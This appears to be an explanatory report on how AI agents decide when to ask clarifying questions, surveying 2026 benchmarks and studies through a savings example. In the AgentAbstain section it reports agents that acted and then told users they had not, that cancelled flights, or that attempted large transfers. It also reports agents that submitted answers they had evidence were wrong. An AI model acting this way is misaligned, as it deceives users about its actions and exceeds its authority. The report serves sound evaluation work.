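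A draft can be workable and still not be what the user asked for. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes this problem in an agent that turns written briefs into engineering designs. An agent might add a sensible-looking solid pad that nobody requested, which changes how much material the design may use. In the paper's tests, the agent's wrong specifications passed the automatic checks because those checks covered only whether a problem was solvable. An agent that shows a draft should therefore mark the parts it filled in itself. In the savings case, it would mark "one year", which it supplied, but not "$20,000", which came from the user.

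### Rewriting the savings question

Here is a poor question for the saver: "To maximise your yield I recommend a one-year term product. You have no near-term liquidity requirements, correct?"

The saver may not know what a liquidity requirement is. The wording encourages a "yes" and presents the deposit as the better choice before the agent knows whether it is. The question also leaves out the penalty. If the saver does need some of the money, the agent can't learn how much from a "no".

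A better version would be: "Do you expect to spend any of this $20,000 in the next twelve months? For example, you paid $6,000 in tuition last April. You could answer 'no', 'yes' with a rough amount and date, or 'not sure'. A one-year deposit would earn you about $200 more than an easy-access account, but if you had to take the money out early you'd end up about $600 worse off."

Each reply now leads to a different plan. If the saver says "no", the agent opens the deposit. If they say "yes, $6,000 in April", it keeps that amount accessible and puts the rest in the deposit. If they say "not sure", it uses the easy-access account. Mentioning last year's tuition helps the saver remember, but it might make them think only of tuition, so the question asks about any spending. If the agent also needs to know which current account to use, it should ask in the same message. In a second test for *ProCompNav*,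 14 of 20 people preferred to get their questions together.

### What people do after they have answered

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that answering an assistant's questions makes people check its work less carefully. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it replied. Each participant saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

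People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a reply, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't been asked any. The first group was also more satisfied, felt better understood, and accepted 52% of the faulty replies without changes, while the other group accepted 39%. Some of the first group's extra confidence was justified, because their replies followed the preferences they had just given, whereas the other group's followed preferences picked at random. But the faulty replies still broke a stated requirement.

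People were more likely to miss a mistake when it concerned a subject the assistant had asked about. In one task, the assistant asked whether the user would install a smart lock themselves. The faulty reply respected that choice but gave a delivery time of two weeks, when the lock had to be in place within one. People accepted 60% of faulty replies when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about.

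The usual calculation of a question's value leaves out this effect. If a question makes the user less watchful, the agent has to be more careful afterwards. Suppose the saver had said at the start that they didn't want to use a particular bank, and then answered the question about cash. The agent should check its plan against both statements, because the saver may see that the plan respects their answer about April and not notice that it uses that bank.

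### Stating an assumption and going on

An agent can state its assumptions and continue without interrupting the user. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes this from treating an unsupported guess as fact and from going ahead while also asking the question. An agent may also leave out the part of the task it was unsure about without telling the user.

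Wen and colleagues measured how often each response occurs in research agents. They tested two agents trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Nothing in the instructions suggested that a question might be incomplete. A model then sorted the runs by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Its labels agreed closely with the researchers' on a sample of 192 answers.

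The table shows the results for two of the three sets of questions when the researchers removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences from them. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well a report met the needs expressed in the complete question.

| Questions | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice | Score with complete question | Score with incomplete question |
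|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.840 | 0.334 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.457 | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 0.391 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 0.431 | 0.259 |

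DR Tulu stated an assumption in half of its runs on DeepResearch Bench, and its score still fell by 44%. One of its reports on another question shows how this can happen. The complete question was about how temperature affects the traps that a particular species of fungus builds to catch worms. When the question had only "a fungus" in place of the species, DR Tulu stated that it would cover two kinds of fungi, and did so. The reader could see how it had interpreted the question but still got a report largely about something else, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

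An agent that is open about a guess gives the user a chance to correct it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use that chance. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether an agent's answers were correct, sometimes with an ordinary log of its steps and sometimes with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the log, no meaningful difference. With the new display, they took about 230 seconds to catch an error instead of 271, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The sample is tiny. The display also had other new features, such as green ticks beside requirements that the agent counted as met, so the listed assumptions may not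 have caused the higher confidence.

A stated assumption has to reach the user while the step is still easy to reverse, and it has to be easy to check. "I put the money in the easy-access account because I wasn't sure when you'd need it" is enough. A note sent after the agent has opened the deposit is not, because by then the saver will have to pay for any mistake they find. A long list of assumptions also leaves the user to work out which ones matter. A participant in an earlier round of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research suggested ordering them by importance, which would help.

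### No reply, and "you decide"

Users often don't answer. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several devices, sensibly doesn't count an expired question, a cancellation or a broken channel as approval. A saver's silence may be weak evidence that they don't need the cash, but they still haven't agreed to lock it up.

The question should also stay open after the agent stops waiting for an answer. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of agents, a timeout leaves the question unresolved. If the work continues, the agent continues to treat the missing information as a known limitation, and a supervising agent may seek an answer or change the plan so that the answer is no longer needed. In the savings case, the agent could repeat the question when it reports that it has used the easy-access account.

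"You decide" is harder to interpret, because the user may be indifferent, unsure of the answer, or just busy. If the question was which of two similar banks to use, the agent can simply choose. But it can't decide whether the saver has a tuition bill in April. For a question like that, it should treat "you decide" much as a broker treats a refusal to answer, and choose something that will be acceptable either way. The reply also covers only the question the agent asked, so a saver who lets the agent pick the bank hasn't given it permission to pick the amount.

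### Contradictions and changes of mind

Suppose the saver said on Monday that tuition is due in April, and on Thursday that they won't need any of the $20,000 this year. Both could be true if, say, a grandparent is paying the bill. Like a financial firm faced with inconsistent objectives, the agent should ask: "On Monday you mentioned tuition in April. Will that come from somewhere else?" If the next step is easy to reverse, the agent can instead follow the newer statement and say that it has done so.

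When a user clearly changes their mind, the agent has to stop using the old instruction. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and tool use, and found the models bad at this. In one task, a user buying 4 bags suggests buying 2 instead, then either confirms the change or drops the idea. The correct total is $150 if the user confirms the change and $300 if they drop it.

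Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 91.7% of the tasks when a single message contained all the details, but only 55.4% when the same details arrived over several messages. They solved 51.0% if the user also asked two questions about a requirement without changing it, and 49.9% if the user proposed a change and accepted it. They did slightly worse, at 47.4%, if the user proposed a change and then rejected it.

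Chen and colleagues examined the tasks that models got right without the interruption and wrong with it. Of these wrong answers, 60% contained the rejected idea after a rejected change, and 31% contained the old requirement after an accepted one. They call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, because the models seem to treat anything mentioned in the conversation as an instruction. Repetition made the confusion worse, and in four models accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points after the user had proposed and rejected four changes, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of neutral questions.

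This matters for an agent that discusses options with its user. If the saver asks about putting half the money in shares and then decides against it, the agent might later treat the shares as part of the plan. As a precaution, the agent can write a new statement of the task after each change, leaving out whatever the user has dropped, and work from that. The models solved 90.9% of the changed tasks when a single message stated the new version directly, so a clean statement should help. But the agent still has to understand the user's decision correctly to write one.

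The user may also change their instructions while the agent is acting. In *Nexus*, the agent reads new instructions at safe points between actions, and they don't undo what it has already done. An action elsewhere may still be running after the agent stops waiting for it. If the saver writes "don't do it" while a transfer is under way, the agent has to check with the bank before telling them that the money hasn't moved.

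### Stored preferences that have gone stale

An answer that was correct when the user gave it can mislead the agent a year later. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that agents often store fragments of what a user said or did without working out what they imply about the user now. Such an agent may order the wrong wine, or none, if all it has is a few past purchases and one bad review. It also can't tell a one-off instruction from a standing preference, so it may take "lock it up this time" to mean that the user likes fixed deposits.

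An agent can also apply a preference beyond the purpose for which the user gave it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes how an agent can gradually come to treat a user's liking for fast checkout as permission to make purchases without confirmation. To prevent this, the agent should store which tasks and tools a preference applies to, how long it lasts, and whether it is a suggestion or an instruction. The survey also notes that existing tests reward agents for following preferences, but none rewards an agent for correctly declining to apply one that has lapsed.

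*STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise outdated memories, recommends deciding explicitly which memories are out of date and archiving them. It also warns that a mistaken update can overrule a preference that still holds. Archiving is therefore safer than deleting, because the agent can restore the preference if the user objects. Some answers apply only for a stated period. If the saver says in December 2026 that they won't need the money for twelve months, the agent should stop relying on that in December 2027, or sooner if they mention losing their job.

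### What the agent should record

Ge and colleagues' system keeps a list of gaps and marks each one "asked" once it has put the question to the user, without treating the gap as resolved. Agents should make the same distinction, because users often reply without answering. They should also record where each reply came from, because Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPI* that agents are more open to malicious instructions while seeking clarification.

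For the savings request, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether the user expects to spend any of the $20,000 in the next twelve months |
| Steps waiting for the answer | Opening any account with a withdrawal penalty |
| Status | Answered (it could also be waiting, declined, left to the agent, or replaced by a later answer) |
| The user's words and their source | "Tuition again in April, about the same", typed by the user in the app |
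| The agent's reading | About $6,000 must be available by 1 April |
| Where it applies, and until when | This $20,000 only, until the user has paid the tuition |
| Ideas no longer in force | Putting the whole amount in the deposit |

Keeping the user's own words next to the agent's interpretation makes a misunderstanding easier to find. Here, "about the same" could mean $6,500 if the fees have gone up, so the agent should keep a little more than $6,000 available.

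## Measuring whether an agent asks when it should

Most tests of AI agents check only whether the task ended correctly, so they can't show whether the agent asks when it should. Suppose a developer tries a savings agent on 100 people, 20 of whom will need their cash within the year. An agent that always opens the fixed deposit without asking will be right for 80 of them, and the test will score those 80 cases the same as if the agent had asked.

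Agents sometimes pick the right item by luck. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that carry out requests on websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. Some requests could refer to more than one item, so the agent should find out which one the user means. Four models made 112 attempts at 28 such tasks and chose the right item in 78. In 69 of those, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. Only three of the 78 followed an answer that settled which item the user meant.

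### What a fair test needs

A better test gives the agent each task twice, once complete and once with a detail missing. The complete version shows whether the agent can do the work, so the developer can tell whether the missing detail caused a failure on the incomplete one. It also shows whether the agent asks when nothing is missing.

Each test task must leave out a detail that the agent can't guess or look up. Otherwise a good agent would go ahead without asking and lose points for it. Designers can check for this by running agents that can't ask questions and throwing out the tasks they still solve.

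A test also needs to penalize questions, or an agent could score well by asking about everything. It could score agents in money, as in the savings calculation, by subtracting the cost of each interruption from the amount the agent gains for the saver. The main tests instead count questions and successes, which is easier but gives a font choice the same weight as a bank transfer.

Finally, the test has to check the result as well as the questions, since an agent can ask a good question and ignore the answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) measures the two separately for agents that search for information in stages. Of the checkpoints at which an agent asked something, one score is the share where it asked the right question, and the other is the share where it also went on to get past the checkpoint. An agent that asked at ten checkpoints, asked the right question at six and got past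 three of those would score 60% and 30%.

### How HiL-Bench works

The best-known test of this judgment is Scale AI's HiL-Bench, described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database questions from the BIRD benchmark, choosing ones that the best models could usually solve. Human annotators then added three to five gaps to each, 1,131 in total.

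In 42% of the gaps, information is missing, as when a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

Each gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, have one definite answer, and grow out of the existing task. The agent also had to be unable to guess the answer, find it in the materials, or infer it from the answer to another gap. Annotators couldn't use common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, which an experienced programmer would guess. Trinh and colleagues also ran models on the tasks and required that they solve no more than 5% without a way to ask,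 and that at least one solve close to 90% when given all the answers.

The agent asks its questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model behind the tool compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". This makes the results repeatable, but the tool is stricter than most people. It rejects questions that are too broad, and it answers a question about two gaps as if it concerned only one. An agent that put all its questions in one message, as most people in the *ProCompNav* test preferred, would do badly on HiL-Bench.

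The tool also makes mistakes. When people checked it, it recognised 91% of the questions that deserved an answer. If it rejects the other 9% at random, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps will get all four answers 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The agent can rephrase a rejected question, but it may reasonably conclude from the rejection that the detail doesn't matter.

Most of the gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the ask_human tool, but no access to the databases or the business documents. It asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had that access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself. Some of the drop may come from the tool's strictness, since an agent that hasn't seen the database can ask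 only general questions, which the tool rejects. Even so, the result is good evidence that an agent will miss many gaps if it asks all its questions at the start.

### Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, a version of the F1 score that Fang and colleagues used to test CONTRA:

Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

Recall = gaps the agent asked about / all gaps in the task

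Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.128 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't raise its score by flooding the user with questions. If this agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

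An agent that asks one relevant question and guesses the other four details has perfect precision and 20% recall. Its Ask-F1 is 33%, which ranks it above the agent that found four gaps with 50 questions. That ranking may be right for a small job, but before a $20,000 transfer many people would rather put up with 46 useless questions than have four important details guessed. Ask-F1 can't reflect this because it weights every gap equally and ignores how much harm a mistake would do. It is also undefined for a task without gaps, because recall would be zero divided by zero.

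### The results of April 2026

HiL-Bench reports task results as Pass@3, the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of three attempts. The table gives the main results from April 2026.

| Model | Tasks | Pass@3 with complete information | Pass@3 when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
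| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
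| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The falls are large partly because an agent needs the answer to every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% of tasks it solved. A moderate weakness in noticing gaps is therefore enough to produce most of the fall.

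The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task on average, although the average task had almost four gaps. They tended to make a wrong assumption and continue. For example, when GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, it searched for badges of any kind. In another task, it used a column called "economic_resilience" even though the documents stated that the column did not exist in the database. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant.

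Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a problem and still didn't ask about it. Trinh and colleagues classified 20 of its failures on database tasks as pursuing the wrong aim or inventing information. In eight of them, it had the ask_human tool but submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Eight cases are not many, but they suggest that a model can detect a problem without asking about it.

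A longer table in the paper adds six models. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29% of all 300 tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at asking than GLM-5.1, with an Ask-F1 of 43% against 30%, but GLM made better use of the answers it got and solved about as many tasks, 21% against Gemini's 20%.

### The leaderboard in December 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33. The margins of error at the top are about four points either way, so the order of the first few models could easily be different.

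The ranking doesn't label its score, but it is almost certainly Pass@3. Nearly all the scores match a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks and 77.33% is 232), and Ask-F1 would not produce that pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex has 4.33 in the ranking, which is close to the 4% of tasks it solved in the paper and far from its Ask-F1 of 28%.

The two sets of results can't be compared directly. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of the tasks in the paper and 38.33% in the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 20% to 35.33%, but GPT-5.4 rose only from 9% to 9.67%. These are the same models, so the test conditions probably changed in a way that helps some more than others. The commentary on Scale Labs' page still gives the April results, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at 24%. Comparing scores within the December ranking, where the leader solves about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, is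 a better way to judge progress.

The leader's score of 79.67 may also be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. In April, the four main models solved between 75% and 89% of the tasks when they had complete information, so some failures had nothing to do with asking. Newer models would probably do better with complete information. Scale Labs lists a best score of 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of fully specified software tasks. Running the December models on the HiL-Bench tasks with complete information would show how many of their remaining failures come from missed questions. Some of the improvement may come from training on tasks of this kind, which Trinh and colleagues found effective.

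Pass@3 is a generous measure for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, because a saver's agent gets only one chance to move the money. If a model scores 79.67% on Pass@3 and its three attempts at each task are independent, its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 41% to 80%. It is 41% if every task is equally hard for the model, and 80% if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

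### Holding back only when it should

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so an agent that always assumed something was missing would always be right. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in one respect that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing value, a failing tool or two records that contradict each other. In that case, the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. It passes the pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

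An agent that always acts or always refuses passes no pairs. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* passes *p* × (1 − *p*) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

The tasks run in 42 simulated environments. When a task would change something, such as an account balance, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final message declined or asked. The agent passes the flawed version only if it did not act and its message made that clear. A pipeline of language models generated the tasks. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

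Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all from May 2026 or earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. A model that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on its flawed version.

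The two leaders reached almost the same score in different ways, so the score alone isn't enough to choose between them. Gemini completed 90.5% of the sound tasks and held back on 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Claude completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Claude's record would suit someone handing over their savings, and Gemini's would suit someone who wants a lot of easily corrected work done.

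Models did best when the tools were plainly inadequate for the job, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28%. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something, holding back on 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved an action and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. This is worrying because the value of asking depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do.

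On the flawed tasks, models did not act and made that clear in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they went ahead with the action. In 17.8% they did not act but never told the user that there was a problem. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), they acted and then told the user that they had not. This failure is the rarest but the worst for a saver, who would have no reason to check the account. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

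AgentAbstain gives a refusal the same credit as a question and ends the run after either one. It can therefore show whether an agent stops when it should, but not whether the agent would have asked a useful question or interpreted the reply correctly.

### Different software around the same model

A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and decides what stays in its context. The HiL-Bench ranking uses one harness, SWE-agent, for nearly every model, which makes the models comparable. But a harness can encourage or discourage questions, and people use models in other harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex.

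*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined five models with four harnesses and gave every combination 48 tasks, each in seven versions. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Every combination attempted each version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Huang and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the work and respected the constraints in the complete version of the task. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, they took each run in which an agent asked and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The table shows averages over all 20 combinations.

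| Version of the task | Finished | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
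| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal usually gets stuck, so it has a reason to ask. When a constraint was missing, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke that constraint. Answering the agents' questions would have raised success by only about three points, because they seldom asked. Likewise, in the savings request, an agent can transfer the money into the fixed deposit whether or not the saver has a tuition bill.

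Judging an agent by a rule it never received may seem unfair, and the tasks make a breach likely by offering tools that break the rule. Some of these rules forbid opening protected files or using someone's credentials, and a careful agent might check before doing either, even without an instruction. For more arbitrary rules, the zero reflects the test's design as much as any failure of judgment. The estimates with answers are also generous, since one reply rarely supplies everything in the complete request.

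The harness affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, though mostly because of NullClaw.

The ranking also depended on whether an agent had to succeed once or every time. On the incomplete versions, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1% of tasks, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw's. But NullClaw's agents succeeded in all three attempts on 12.1% of tasks, compared with 9.7% for Codex's. Succeeding every time matters more when choosing an agent to handle payments.

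Small changes in instructions can make a large difference too. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses. With the default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 had a Pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 had 3%. Both have their own tool for asking questions but hardly used it, in some cases because the built-in instructions discourage questions once the agent has started work. With new instructions and an added ask_human tool, Codex reached 53%, but Claude Code reached only 15%.

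When Codex was told that it must ask questions or fail, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's rose by only 0.9 under the same instruction, and it improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. A low score can therefore mean that the product discourages questions, not that the model can't tell when to ask one. A high score can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra did worse on complete tasks when Li, Cao and colleagues forced it to ask, so an agent told that it will fail unless it asks would probably pester users whose requests were complete. This wouldn't lower the agent's Ask-F1 on HiL-Bench, which has no complete requests.

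### What simulated users leave out

Unlike most people, the simulated user behind the ask_human tool answers at once, has all the necessary information, and never loses patience or changes their mind. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a test with more difficult simulated users. It adapts tasks from WebShop, an online shopping test, and from the shop and airline parts of τ²-bench, in which agents serve customers.

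The simulated user's first request may leave out a requirement, rest on a false assumption or be badly worded. The user has limited patience, and each question uses some of it, while a rejected proposal uses more. When too little is left for another exchange, the agent has to act on what it knows. The user may also change their mind during the conversation, sometimes because of the agent's own question, without fully announcing the change. There are five kinds of user, based on research into decision-making: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. A program decides what the user reveals, and a language model only puts it into words, so the model can't give away information by accident.

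On WebShop, an agent that never asked questions succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a simple agent that asked and 58.0% for the best method tested. Asking helped more when agents had to change orders or bookings. On shop-order tasks, success rose from 49.9% without questions to 67.6% with simple questions, and on airline tasks it rose from 46.6% to 55.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also separate "earned" success, in which the agent drew out everything the user had left unsaid, from "inferred" success, in which it got the right result without doing so. On WebShop, the simple asking agent had an earned success on 19.2% of tasks and an inferred one on 31.4%, so most of its successes were inferred even though it could ask. This distinction would be useful in any test that lets agents ask. An inferred success may be a lucky guess, but the agent may also have correctly worked out an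 unstated wish from the context and saved the user a question.

These users are still artificial. Language models that read only the users' messages could tell the five types apart well above chance, which shows that the types behave differently, but not that people behave like any of them. Each simulated user always has a definite wish, even if it changes, whereas a real saver may not have decided what they want. The check on REVOIR's conversations suggested that simulated users can also be harder to please than people.

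Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 real sessions with a commercial agent over ten weeks. Among the sessions on which two automated judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user requested and what they wanted. On average, those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores. The judges relied on the platform's account of what each user wanted, so the true share could be higher or lower.

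This share matters because a developer learns little about needless questions from a test made up entirely of incomplete tasks. Suppose an agent asks a question on 90% of incomplete requests and 20% of complete ones. That test would show none of its needless questions. If a quarter of everyday requests are incomplete, the agent asks an average of 22.5 necessary questions and 15 needless ones per 100 requests, so 40% of its questions are needless. To measure this, a developer needs a mix of complete and incomplete tasks in roughly realistic proportions.

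No one loses anything when an agent fails one of these simulated tests. A simulated saver losing $600 counts as a failed task, just as a report with the wrong heading does. Users also behave differently when their own money is involved. They may welcome a question about a large transfer that they would ignore in a study, or approve a familiar payment without reading it. Simulations are inexpensive and allow exact comparisons, so they are useful for choosing between methods, but they are a weak basis for setting how often an agent should interrupt people.

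### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own products shows what happens with real users, but has no answer key. It looked at 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, a turn being the stretch from when the agent starts work until it stops, and had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
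| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of these stops were explicitly about an unclear request. Many of the choices between approaches are probably clarifying questions too, since they ask what the user prefers. The requests for approval are confirmation requests. Programming tests such as HiL-Bench focus on missing facts with one right answer, so they don't cover the most common reason for stopping.

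Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This would fit an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty, because complex tasks leave more open, but an agent that asked at random every few minutes would also ask more on longer tasks. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and may not be stopping at the right moments. Product features could also affect the figures, it says, such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code draws up a plan before it starts.

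In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, in which people gave Claude Code new input without being asked, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these interruptions may mark points where Claude Code should have asked a question. Others correct plain mistakes that no question would have prevented. In a further 5% of interruptions, the user changed the requirements, which the agent could hardly have foreseen.

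The study is also limited to one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude Code users are mostly programmers, who can test the result and undo a change. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent could therefore have a good record overall and still ask too rarely before the few irreversible actions. To find out, a developer would have to look at those actions separately and record whether the agent asked first, what the user replied, and whether the reply changed what the agent did.

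## Training an agent to ask when it should

If an agent asks too rarely, its developer can rewrite its instructions, make it estimate the value of each question, or train the model to judge better when to ask. Training needs a description of good behaviour and a way to score it.

### What developers' rules say about asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats a misunderstood request as a safety risk. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the spec says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should also take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email.

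OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can't override the highest rules, but even hints in the context can override the lowest ones, called guidelines. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in an earlier version. A developer whose instructions merely imply that the agent should work without interruption could therefore stop it from asking questions. That is reasonable for a program that formats documents overnight, but a developer might also do it by accident.

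Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns against treating unhelpfulness as automatically safe, which is a reason not to ask needless questions. Neither company's rule gives a threshold for asking, and "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide when a question is warranted. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully reflect the spec, so the spec is better evidence of the company's aims than of its models' behavior.

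### Why rating single replies rewards guessing

Laidlaw and colleagues argued that models ask too little because people rate their replies one at a time. As a made-up example, suppose raters score replies to the savings request from 0 to 10. They give 8 for recommending the right account, 1 for the wrong one, and 4 for a question, because it hasn't helped anyone yet. If the fixed deposit is right for 80% of savers, recommending it without asking scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 on average. That is higher than the 4 for asking, so training pushes the model to guess.

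An agent that asked first would find the right account every time. If the raters scored the whole conversation, it would earn 8, or 7 after they took off a point for the inconvenience. Asking would then score only slightly higher than guessing, because a $600 loss barely changes a score on a ten-point scale.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to answer rather than ask. Zhang and colleagues removed the goal, and sometimes some of the details, from real requests to a commercial assistant. None of the seven models asked a question about more than 10.8% of these requests, and larger models were not consistently better. When a prompt encouraged one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask, it did so for 38.4% of requests with a vague goal, up from 1.6%. The paper concludes that training suppresses an ability the model already has.

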